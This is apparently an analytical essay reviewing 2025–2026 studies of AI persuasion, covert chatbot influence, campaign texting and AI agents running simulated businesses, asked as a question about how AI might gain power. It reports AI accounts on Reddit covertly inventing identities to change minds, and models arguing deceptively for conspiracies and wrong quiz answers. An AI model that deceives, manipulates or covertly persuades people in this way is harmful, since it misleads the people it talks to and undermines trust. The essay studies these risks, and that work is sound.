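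The method doesn't seem to depend on falsehood, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims and became no more persuasive. Truth matters more when the position itself is false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could move belief substantially in either direction, but telling them to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting the conspiracies. A persuader that relies on a large supply of facts is less effective when few true ones support its position.

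Supplying information quickly is also less of an advantage when an expert opponent can answer. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a model took part in formal debates against human experts, and independent raters picked the winners. It won 51.2% of the time and came sixth of 21 debaters. Raters generally scored it above the humans for clarity and confidence but no higher for evidence, originality or how convincing it was. The format and measure of success differ from those in the chat experiments, so the contrast is only suggestive. Like the debate raters, though, investors and party committees usually hear from rival applicants.

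### Persuading without a plan

A persuader who keeps supplying relevant facts doesn't need to work out what the listener is thinking. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which this approach would fail. The game tests whether a player can plan using theory of mind, the ability to understand what others do in terms of what they believe and want.

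The persuader and the listener discuss three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI systems, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the listener to choose, say, proposal A. The listener knows only five of the effects and starts out preferring C. If it learned all nine, it would choose B. It will choose A only if it learns of two particular effects and the persuader withholds others. The persuader therefore has to find out what the listener knows and wants, then decide what to leave out.

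At first the listener was a simple program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and changed its mind only in response to relevant facts. When the persuader could see the program's knowledge and preferences on the screen, OpenAI's model o3 won 65% of games and human players won 22%. When the persuader had to ask about them, o3 won 6%, no better than chance, and the humans won 29%. The humans asked more questions and disclosed about half as many facts. o3 tended to disclose facts before finding out which ones would help.

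The researchers then replaced the program with human listeners, who could act on their own opinions. With the listener's views hidden, o3 won 43% of games and human persuaders won 37%, which is not a reliable difference. With some of the listener's views shown, o3 won 94% and the humans 54%. These percentages are rough, because o3 played only 41 usable games in this version. But o3 had gone from almost never winning to doing at least as well as people, while asking less than one question per game about what the listener thought. Human listeners volunteer information and put up with facts they don't need.

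o3's failure against the program might reflect poor memory or difficulty with the program's terse replies, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge. o3 also dates from April 2025, and newer models may well play the game better. Neither point changes the more important result, that o3 could persuade people without the kind of planning the game required. Similarly, the models in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) swayed both opponents and audiences in debates but could not show that they understood how good an argument was or whether it had supporting premises.

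When a model wins an argument in a chat, we can't infer that it has modelled the other person and planned accordingly. That matters for the longer routes to power, where saying too much can weaken the speaker's position. For example, a prospective tenant who tells the landlord everything relevant, including that he has to leave his current home on Friday, will probably pay more rent.

### Donations and the follow-up

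The claim-density account comes from studies of what people said they believed. Getting people to act may take something else. Hackenburg and colleagues report that an earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), found that effects on attitudes can be uncorrelated with effects on behaviour, so their fourth study measured donations. After a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

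Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and its donors also gave more. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks the study overstates its result because decisions about fractions of a pound may not be much like real donation decisions. Participants were also giving away money they had just received, and the means to donate was already on the screen.

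Even so, the result is hard to explain by the number of claims alone, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that conversations packed with information had been less effective at producing political action. Participants' ratings suggest that the AI did other things as well. It outscored the canvassers most clearly on helping people form a definite plan to give and on leading them from small commitments to larger ones. But the ratings may be unreliable, because people rated the AI higher on all seven techniques in the questionnaire, and those it had convinced may have thought well of everything about the conversation.

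The AI's strategy still relied partly on information, and the researchers had chosen it. They told Claude to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves, because earlier research had found that such facts move people to act. The study therefore shows that a model can carry out a good fundraising strategy better than professionals can carry out their own. It doesn't show that the model would have found this strategy itself, or would have switched to it from general arguments when the aim changed from winning agreement to raising money.

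In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again. Among the 2,782 people from the first three studies who answered, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effects therefore lasted at least as well as the humans', and people who had only been trying to please the researchers would probably not have kept their new opinions for months. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, so much of the loss seems to come early.

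Participants in the donation study received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it they gave. The charity still has the original donations, though, and a persuader who wants a single payment needs the effect to last only until the payment goes through. But someone seeking a party post needs support that lasts until the day of the vote, and by then a single conversation held months earlier would have lost most of its effect.

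## What stands between a persuasive conversation and its effects

A campaign that hopes to win votes through conversation has to reach people, hold their attention, change their views, make the change last until the vote, and get them to act on it. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only the change in views. Because they pay participants to talk with a chatbot, they don't test whether a campaign could reach people or hold their attention.

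The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, in which a voter first receives a message and then accepts or rejects it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that research on language models has dealt almost entirely with acceptance, although campaigns spend heavily just to get voters to pay attention. How well AI does at the first step tells us something about mediated routes as well as about persuasion, because receiving a message depends on whether other people choose to listen.

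### Changing a view and getting an act

AI can get people to act, at least when the action is easy. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 spent about seven minutes trying to persuade people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The researchers counted only people who completed a form on a separate website, where they gave a name and email address and accepted future emails from the organisation behind the petition. Compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about something neutral, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

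A more tedious task produced a weaker result. In the first experiment, participants could also raise money for the organisation by clicking up to 100 times. The persuasive conversation added 2.3 clicks on average, but this effect was no longer distinguishable from zero when the researchers excluded one petition, about child poverty.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the conversations that changed opinions most also brought in the most signatures. Across the first experiment's 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the second experiment's eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18. These figures compare group averages, so they don't mean that people sign petitions regardless of what they think. With only 15 groups in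 one comparison and eight in the other, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

The results for particular strategies are more convincing. Telling the model to supply facts about the issue raised people's support for the petition the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the model mix all the techniques raised it by 23.7. Similarly, in the first experiment, the instruction to supply facts had almost three times as large an effect on support as other instructions, but about the same effect on signing.

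The conversations also changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but gained signatures mainly from those who already had. Political scientists call the second effect mobilisation, and it requires no change of mind. The lead over champion debaters that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in opinions is therefore a poor guide to how many signatures a model would collect, and their donation test is better evidence about action. Mobilisation can still be very useful to someone seeking power. A candidate for a party post may gain more from a hundred sympathisers who turn up to vote than from a hundred opponents who become slightly less hostile.

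Participants could sign within minutes of a conversation that the researchers had paid them to have. Hackenburg and colleagues call this "captive attention". Because all eight strategies worked fairly well, they suspect that the main obstacle to getting people to act is engaging them in the first place, and that technique matters less.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

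Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to about 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

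The comparison doesn't show why the covert chatbot did so badly. People who mostly want help with recipes and spreadsheets may hardly mention economic policy in eight weeks, so the chatbot may have had few chances to argue. Or it may have had plenty of chances but argued less forcefully because it had to stay hidden. A persuader could have the chatbot raise the subject itself, but users might notice, or find it annoying and switch to another chatbot.

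The result also bears on Altman's worry that a model everyone talks to might subtly convince people of something by accident. If eight weeks of deliberate argument moves opinion by a point, accidental influence over the same period is probably no stronger. But chatbots are already widely used, and a 1-point effect among 100 million users would amount to a million people. Altman was also imagining influence that went on for much longer than eight weeks.

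### What it costs to reach a voter

Campaigns don't usually own a popular chatbot, so they have to pay for people's attention, and Chen and colleagues estimated how much. They first ran two survey experiments with 10,417 Americans, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates and real campaign advertisements. In the experiment with a follow-up, both the chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later.

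The researchers then spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat, which led to 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. A second set of advertisements offered $1 for taking part. The researchers also calculated the cost of recruiting through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Dividing the cost of a conversation by the lasting effect of 5 percentage points gives the cost of persuading one voter. For example, if a conversation costs $3.68, persuading one voter costs $3.68 divided by 0.05, or about $74.

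| Method | Cost per conversation or viewing | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through unpaid Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

The chatbot looks cheaper because Chen and colleagues assumed that it would keep its whole effect outside the survey, while the video would keep only 1%. People pay less attention to a YouTube advertisement than to a video in a survey, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would remain. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was the 1% they used. They acknowledge that this may favor the chatbot. At 14%, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and the chatbot would cost roughly seven to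 ten times as much.

Chatbots were also hard to use on a large scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to every one of them would persuade about 5,500. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering payment, 73 (less than 1%) wrote two or more messages to the chatbot. If the same share of 130 million adults did so, the campaign would persuade about 57,000 people. That estimate may be too high, because the advertisements came from a university, and people tend to respond better to universities than to other organisations. "Persuaded" here means only that someone supports a policy in a survey five weeks later, and getting that person to vote would cost extra.

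Models have become more persuasive since then. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that they were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models doing best and Grok worst. A model that is twice as persuasive halves the cost per persuaded voter, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to start a conversation.

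A persuader could avoid this problem by having the AI write messages instead of holding conversations. This would probably lose about a third of the effect, since conversations with two GPT models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than static messages in 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Messages would still have a larger total effect if they reached more than about one and a half times as many people as conversations would. However, the participants in those experiments had agreed to read the messages, unlike people scrolling past them on a phone.

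### One hundred thousand text messages

In the 2026 US midterm elections, some campaigns held conversations with voters much like those in the experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that texted voters using material the campaigns had approved. The chatbots could hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters cared about and, in some cases, try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in West Virginia, used one even though he said he was "personally pretty against AI".

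Tadepalli, citing the CBS report, writes that 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Other campaigns' figures vary. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political put the reply rate at 5% to 10%, with 10% to 20% of those who replied exchanging ten or more texts. But the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. Both figures could be right if it texted many people more than once. In a Wisconsin court race, the group Defend Our Courts told Wisconsin Public Radio that it had texted more than 1.1 million voters it considered undecided, and that over 10,000 had replied, which is about 0.9%.

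Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters and gets the response that Tadepalli describes. About 1,700 people reply, and 170 to 340 of them stay engaged. If the chatbot moves those people by 21 points, as the open conversation did in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, it changes the minds of 36 to 71 of them.

This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines a reply rate from one campaign with an effect from an experiment on different people and a different question. The true number could be higher, since people who exchange only a few texts may also change their minds, or lower, since voters who choose to chat with a campaign may already agree with it. Some of the effect would fade before the election. If it faded as fast as it did in Chen and colleagues' study, from 13 points to 5 in five weeks, 14 to 27 voters would remain.

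Even a chatbot that convinced every person who stayed engaged would change only 170 to 340 minds out of 100,000. Raising the reply rate to 10% without improving the chatbot would change slightly more, 210 to 420. These numbers aren't always negligible, since a few hundred votes can decide a close local race, but they are much smaller than a 21-point effect suggests at first sight.

Campaigns may also put people off by contacting them in this way. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and the UK to imagine that a campaigner or an AI chatbot had contacted them about an issue, sometimes to change their opinion. It describes negative reactions both to the use of AI and to attempts to persuade. Experiments that measure only how far opinions move after a conversation would miss these reactions, especially among people who never reply.

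### Elections and influence operations

Tadepalli argues that the persuasive power AI shows in experiments does not carry over to the real world. He notes that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterms and acknowledged that the advertisements weren't very effective. Republicans did about 90% of this spending and lost badly. If the advertisements had worked, he reasons, voters should have swung late to the Republicans, and the polls should have partly missed the swing. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

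This is good evidence that AI advertising can't decide an election by itself, but much weaker evidence about conversation. AI-generated advertisements are usually just cheaper to make than other advertisements, and viewers can't argue with them. An election also has no control group, so the Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. Polls go wrong for many reasons, and they would already have included any opinions that the advertisements changed before the last interviews.

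Tadepalli also considers foreign influence operations, whose operators have few scruples to restrain them. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Its first report covered five operations and rated none above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. That report covers older models and only the operations that OpenAI detected. But the operators lacked an audience, and a more persuasive model would not have given them one.

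Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that persuasiveness is the "easy" part. He thinks getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Simon accepts that the experimental effects are real, but expects such bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future.

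Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, rates current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, even though AI has beaten professional canvassers by a wide margin. This is mainly because Linch gives more weight to AI's apparently modest effects in the world than to the experiments, which use contrived settings. Linch also defines persuasion very broadly, to include seizing attention, building relationships and even inventing ideologies.

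Some of the disagreement about how persuasive AI is therefore comes from different definitions of persuasion. If persuasion means skill at arguing with a willing listener, one can say that AI is already better than experts and that voters' indifference is an outside obstacle. Under a broader definition that includes getting people to listen, the same indifference counts as a failure of skill. The broader definition is more useful for judging whether persuasion leads to power, because someone who wants allies has to get them to listen, however good the arguments are.

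### A covert experiment on Reddit

AI has also done well in an experiment outside the laboratory. In 2025, researchers from Zurich tested AI on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The researchers didn't tell users that some replies came from AI, and they abandoned the study after a backlash. According to Linch, accounts run by GPT-4o ranked at the 98th percentile of real users in changing people's minds.

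Linch compares this with an OpenAI test in which GPT-4o wrote arguments like those on the forum and contractors rated them. GPT-4o reached only about the 78th percentile. The live result was better, but it should have been worse if persuasion always became harder outside the laboratory. The tests measured different things, since contractors judged quality while forum users reported changing their minds. But the comparison at least shows that artificial tests can underestimate how persuasive AI is as well as overestimate it.

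The AI's tactics may explain some of its success. Linch's 2026 analysis of the experiment points out that the accounts invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Linch thinks this readiness to lie matters more than the exact percentile, because people or AI systems that used persuasion to take power illegitimately would probably lie too. Researchers who follow ordinary ethical rules can't easily test such tactics, so their experiments may miss some of what models can do.

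The forum was still an unusually favourable place to argue, because its users had asked strangers to change their minds and were prepared to read long replies. They weren't paid, but they volunteered the attention that Tadepalli thinks makes persuasion easy. The experiment's result is less consistent with his broader claim that persuasion in studies doesn't carry over to the real world.

Invented identities would also be less useful on some other routes to power, because a bank or a party committee often checks who an applicant is. Nobody on the forum could check whether the counsellor existed, and a reader who was moved by the story had no particular reason to try.

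### Acting against one's own interest

Even when people listen, they may be unwilling to do something that harms them. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They thought many tests of persuasion failed to measure this because participants had to give up little or nothing.

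The petitions don't test the prediction. Signing one takes a name and an email address and perhaps leads to some unwanted emails, and most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed with the cause and so were acting on their own views. The donations come a little closer to a test, because people who gave ended up with less money, and AI did better than trained fundraisers at getting them to give. But people often give to charity because they want to, and giving 50 pence of a £1 bonus to Save the Children is hardly against a person's interest in the way that handing savings to a swindler would be.

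Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked more directly at harmful choices in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. In their randomised experiment with 233 people, AI tried to influence decisions about money, such as purchases, and about emotional matters, such as resolving a conflict. The researchers concluded that people are susceptible, which makes the danger more plausible. But people are also susceptible to human swindlers, and the prediction was about whether AI would be better at manipulation than trained people.

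Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also more persuasive than people working for a bonus when both argued for wrong answers in a quiz. Wrong answers reduced the quiz takers' earnings, so AI was better than people at getting them to act against their financial interest. But a bonus doesn't make someone a trained persuader, and the quiz takers presumably thought the advice would help them. The result is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction if that prediction covers people who don't realise they are acting against their interest, as seems reasonable given how fraud works. A proper test would have AI compete with experienced salespeople or fraudsters for sums large enough to matter to the people being persuaded, but few ethics committees would approve it.

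Even if the prediction is right, it may close off few routes to power, because most of them don't require anyone to act against their own interest. A landlord gets rent for a warehouse, and a lender gets interest on a loan. To get either to cooperate, an AI would usually need to offer a good deal and be able to keep its side of it.

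## Acquiring money and goods over many steps

An agent can offer a landlord a good deal only if it has the money. Earning money usually means repeatedly buying things, selling them for more than they cost, and collecting the payments. The objection's second premise is that routes like this need further steps that producing text does not supply. Simulated businesses, a real shop and an experiment with a robot dog provide some direct evidence of how well AI agents manage those steps.

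### The arithmetic of long sequences

Suppose a plan has 50 steps, an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and any uncorrected error ruins the plan. If the agent corrects none of its errors, the plan succeeds about 8% of the time (0.95^50). If it corrects half of them, only 2.5% of steps fail, and the plan succeeds about 28% of the time. Without corrections, the agent would have to get each step right 98.6% of the time for the plan to have an even chance of success.

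On these assumptions, a model can be good at every part of running a business and still nearly always fail to run one. This weakness would hardly show in a short task, because a model with a 95% chance of success at each step would complete three steps 86% of the time.

But the assumptions are often wrong. Errors tend to cluster. An agent that misunderstands its supplier's invoices may get all of them wrong, while one that understands them gets them all right. This concentrates errors in fewer runs, so the chance of a flawless run is higher than 8%. Other links between steps lower that chance, as when overspending in January leaves no money to buy stock in February.

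The agent can also change most plans. If one landlord refuses, it can try another. A single error rarely ruins a business. A shop that misprices one product earns a little less that week, so it is usually more useful to know how much an agent's errors cost than whether it made any.

### Time horizons

A time horizon avoids some of these problems because it measures success at whole tasks, including those in which the model made a mistake and fixed it. As foxphilip explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers first record how long human experts take to do various tasks. They then estimate how a model's chance of success depends on that time, and find the task length at which the chance reaches a threshold, usually 50%.

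In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. It now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. If the number of steps were the main thing keeping agents from running businesses, that obstacle should shrink very quickly.

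Someone with money at stake would want better odds than 50%, which can limit a model to much shorter tasks. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of success on tasks 14.5 hours long and an 80% chance on tasks just over one hour long. If the model failed at a constant rate per hour of work, it would have an 80% chance on tasks about a third as long as those it had a 50% chance on. The much larger gap means that it failed at a fair number of short tasks and succeeded at many long ones, which suggests that length is only part of what makes a task hard.

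These horizons also come largely from software tasks. A programmer can run code to see whether it works and undo a change that breaks it, but a shopkeeper can't undo a bad purchase and may not recognize it as bad for months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that progress may have sped up less on tasks that are harder to check. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on those tasks too, but we can't infer from a 27-hour horizon in software how long a model could run a shop, which mostly involves short tasks whose consequences accumulate.

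### Recognising a problem and acting on it

Tasks with many steps also give a model chances not to act on a correct judgement it has stated, a failure researchers call the knowing-doing gap. For example, a model running a shop can write that stock is low and then order nothing. There is little room for this gap in a persuasive chat about housing, because stating the right argument is the action the task requires.

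Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured the gap in a simple game. The player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible from a set of coloured buttons, each of which pays a random amount around its own average. A good player has to try unfamiliar buttons before settling on a favourite, so a standard formula adds a bonus to the score of any button the player has rarely tried. The researchers told Gemma2 27B, a fairly small model from 2024, to write out the formula, do the calculations and press the button with the highest score.

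The model correctly stated which button to press 87% of the time. When it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it instead pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, looked for a similar gap in newer models. Each model managed the stock of a simulated electronics importer for 26 weeks. Six kinds of hidden problem could arise, such as port congestion or a failing supplier, and the model was given only noisy signs of them, such as longer waits for a berth. Every week it placed an order and wrote an assessment of the situation.

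The researchers compared the model's costs with those of two programs. One followed a fixed ordering rule and did not use the signs. The other used the same signs as the model to calculate how likely each problem was, then chose the cheapest response from a small menu. A skill score of 0 means the model did as well as the fixed rule, and 1 means it did as well as the calculating program. In one run, the fixed rule cost $9,101, the calculating program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the fixed rule, Claude saved $562 and the calculating program saved $2,169, so Claude's score was 0.26.

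Across 50 such runs, all four models recognised 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, typically within a week. But their skill scores ranged from 0.62 for GPT-5.4 and 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 5 to −0.13 for Grok 4.5 and −0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On average, Grok and DeepSeek would have done better by ignoring the signs.

Some models reacted too little to shipping disruptions and others too much. During a long period of port congestion, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified the blockage but stopped ordering because 104 units were already on their way. Many of those units were stuck behind the blockage, and the model was out of stock for four weeks. DeepSeek responded to a two-week canal closure by ordering 80 more units, although it was selling about 20 a week and already had 117 in transit.

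Deb and Krishnan conclude that current agents fail mainly between a correct diagnosis and the costly action it calls for. This failure is broader than the one in the button game, because an agent can know that a port is congested without knowing how much to order. Claude's mistake about the 104 units looks like bad reasoning rather than a failure to follow good reasoning. The calculating program also had an advantage, since it knew the simulation's exact probabilities and the models had only a description in words. But for someone who wants to make money, it matters little whether the agent failed to follow a good plan or never had one.

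In a third experiment, *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid of walls with a key and a locked door. They estimated the model's beliefs about its position from its internal activity, and its preferences among positions from its choices. The model often moved the wrong way even when it had the information it needed. In three examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and then walked into the wall.

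Letting the model reason before it moved cut the researchers' measure of the gap from 0.47 to 0.27. These numbers are rough, because even with reasoning, the estimated preferences predicted only 45% of the model's moves, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. The study also covers only one small model. Still, it suggests that time to reason helps models use what they know, and newer models usually get more of that time.

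### Does the best bargainer end up richest?

Some business simulations require the agent to bargain, so they link the evidence about conversation with the evidence about long tasks. If success in conversation were a good guide to making money, we would expect the best bargainers to end with the most money.

Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) built *CoffeeBench*, a simulation of a small coffee trade with two farmers, two roasters and two retailers. The model under test ran one roaster for 90 simulated days, starting with $7,000. It had to buy green coffee, roast it, sell it before it went stale and keep enough cash to pay its bills. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms, and all six could send each other messages and offers.

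Claude Sonnet 5.5 also earned the most as a roaster in this simulation, with an average net income of $15,925 over three runs. Its offers to farmers averaged 15% below the asking price, while other models' were 2% to 9% below. The farmers refused more of Sonnet's offers but then cut their prices, and it paid about $4 a kilo when other models paid $5 to $7.

GPT-6 Astra earned almost as much, $14,369, without buying cheaply. It sold more than any other model and wrote a program that handled much of its routine trading. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, earned $5,577, and three of the eight models earned less than the $3,163 made by a simple rule-based program. Bargaining was evidently a good way to make money in the coffee trade, but not the only one. When the researchers had Sonnet reason less, it kept most of its profit margin but sold less than half as much and earned far less.

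*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) was a longer and harsher test. Each of 18 models had five attempts at running up to four online shops for a simulated year, starting with 100,000 yuan. The models bargained with suppliers from a pool of 576, of which 152 were frauds. The bargaining score measures how far a model pushed prices from the public reference price (0) towards the lowest price the supplier would accept (1). Accepting a supplier's first quote scores 0.5.

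| Model | Final assets (thousand yuan) | Bargaining score | Share of spending that went to frauds | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,431 | 0.67 | 18.5% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 805 | 0.77 | 3.5% | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 702 | 0.70 | 16.6% | 2 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 259 | 0.81 | 0.1% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 258 | 0.65 | 15.0% | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 190 | 0.78 | 2.1% | 0 of 5 |
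| Qwen3.5-Plus | 1 | 0.63 | 20.1% | 4 of 5 |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at bargaining and avoiding fraud, but it finished eighth. GPT-5.6 Sol finished first by a wide margin, even though it bargained only moderately well and lost more money to fraud than most models. It seems to have made up for this by trading much more, and it used more than three times as many tool calls as Opus 4.7.

Better bargainers tended to finish richer, with some striking exceptions. In the published averages for all 18 models, the rank correlation between bargaining score and final assets is about 0.7, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Part of this correlation probably reflects general ability, since a stronger model is likely to be better at both bargaining and everything else.

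Bargaining in this simulation also differs considerably from the persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Fixed rules determined the suppliers' prices and decisions, and a language model only put them into words, so eloquence probably had little effect. Conversations with suppliers made up just 6% of the models' tool calls. Nearly 72% were for shipping orders, moving to the next day, withdrawing revenue and putting stock on sale.

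Neglecting that routine could bankrupt a shop. Customers' payments spent nine days in escrow and then sat in an online wallet until the model transferred them to its bank account. A shop went bankrupt after ten consecutive mornings with an overdrawn account. On 66 of the 177 mornings when an account was overdrawn, the model could have covered the shortfall by transferring money already in the wallet. Yet 80 of the 90 attempts avoided bankruptcy, even though most involved well over a thousand tool calls. If any single mistake had been enough to ruin an attempt, as in the 50-step calculation, hardly any would have succeeded in avoiding it.

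### Three beginners against the models

Unlike these two simulations, *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested people as well as models, although only three people took part and none had any experience of running an online shop. People and models each ran a simulated shop for a year, starting with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan deposit. They chose products, set prices and managed their cash. There was no bargaining, so the results show how models compare with people when there is nobody to talk to, but can't show whether good bargainers get richer.

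The beginners finished with 217,610 yuan on average. Eight models each ran with two kinds of scaffolding, and the best combination, Qwen3.7-Max with the more elaborate scaffolding, averaged 59,460 yuan, or 27% as much. Six of the 16 combinations did worse than a simple rule-based program.

This is almost the reverse of the results for persuasion. Claude Opus 4.6 raised about three times as much extra money for charity as professional canvassers did, while the newer Claude Opus 4.8 earned at most about a sixth as much as these beginners. The comparison is imperfect because three beginners are a very small sample and the two studies measured quite different things. Stronger models have come out since, but the models in MerchantBench were from the same generation as the AI persuaders or a slightly later one, so their age doesn't explain the difference.

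The people won by selling more. They handled 9,442 orders on average, compared with 1,929 for Qwen3.7-Max, which made more profit on each yuan of sales. The people also kept changing their products to suit the season and spent more on each product as they got richer.

Many models gradually became inactive. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 cut its range from 47 products to three after concluding that this would bring more customers to the remaining products, which was false in this simulation. In one of its runs, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that its shop could not recover, and then did nothing in 355 of the 523 remaining half-day turns. But inactivity can't fully explain the models' low earnings. With the simpler scaffolding, GPT-5.6 Sol was active in almost every turn and still earned less than a fifth as much as the people.

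Still, turning 3,000 yuan into nearly 60,000 is a good result by most standards. If real shops were as easy to run as simulated ones, an agent could make a lot of money and still be much worse at business than a beginner. So even if these steps are hard for models, models might still complete enough of them to get rich.

Another simulation shows how much the ranking of models depends on the business. In *YC-Bench*, He, Jain and colleagues (2026) had 12 models run a start-up for a simulated year with $200,000, choosing contracts and assigning staff to them. Only three consistently finished with more than they started with. Claude Opus 4.6 came first, with an average of $1.27 million, but in E-Commerce Bench it came ninth and went bankrupt in two of its five attempts. We could not have predicted from its success with charity donors which business it would run well.

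### Training agents by trial and reward

Most of the models did not improve over a year the way human shopkeepers usually do. In E-Commerce Bench, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of bargaining prices down as the year went on, even in repeat orders from the same honest supplier. A model's weights don't change while it runs a shop, so it can learn only from what it can still read. When its record of events grew too long, the software deleted the oldest parts, and the model lost anything it had not saved in its notes. The models used only about 2% of their tool calls for notes. In YC-Bench, where the software kept only the last 20 turns, use of notes was the strongest predictor of success.

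Better note-taking might therefore help a good deal, but developers can also train a model on the results of its own actions, which changes its weights. Schmied and colleagues tried this with small models. After training on the button game, a model with 2 billion weights tried more of the buttons, and it tried still more when given an extra reward for untried ones. In noughts and crosses, training raised the same model's average result against an opponent that moved at random from 0.15 to 0.75, on a scale where 1 means winning every game. Against a strong program, it went from losing almost every game to drawing.

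The researchers also trained a small model to imitate a program that followed the standard formula, using records of 32,000 games. The model did about as well as the formula. Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, found no measurable benefit from having models imitate successful persuasive conversations. This may be because the button-game records contained every choice of a player known to be good, whereas a conversation can succeed despite some bad sentences.

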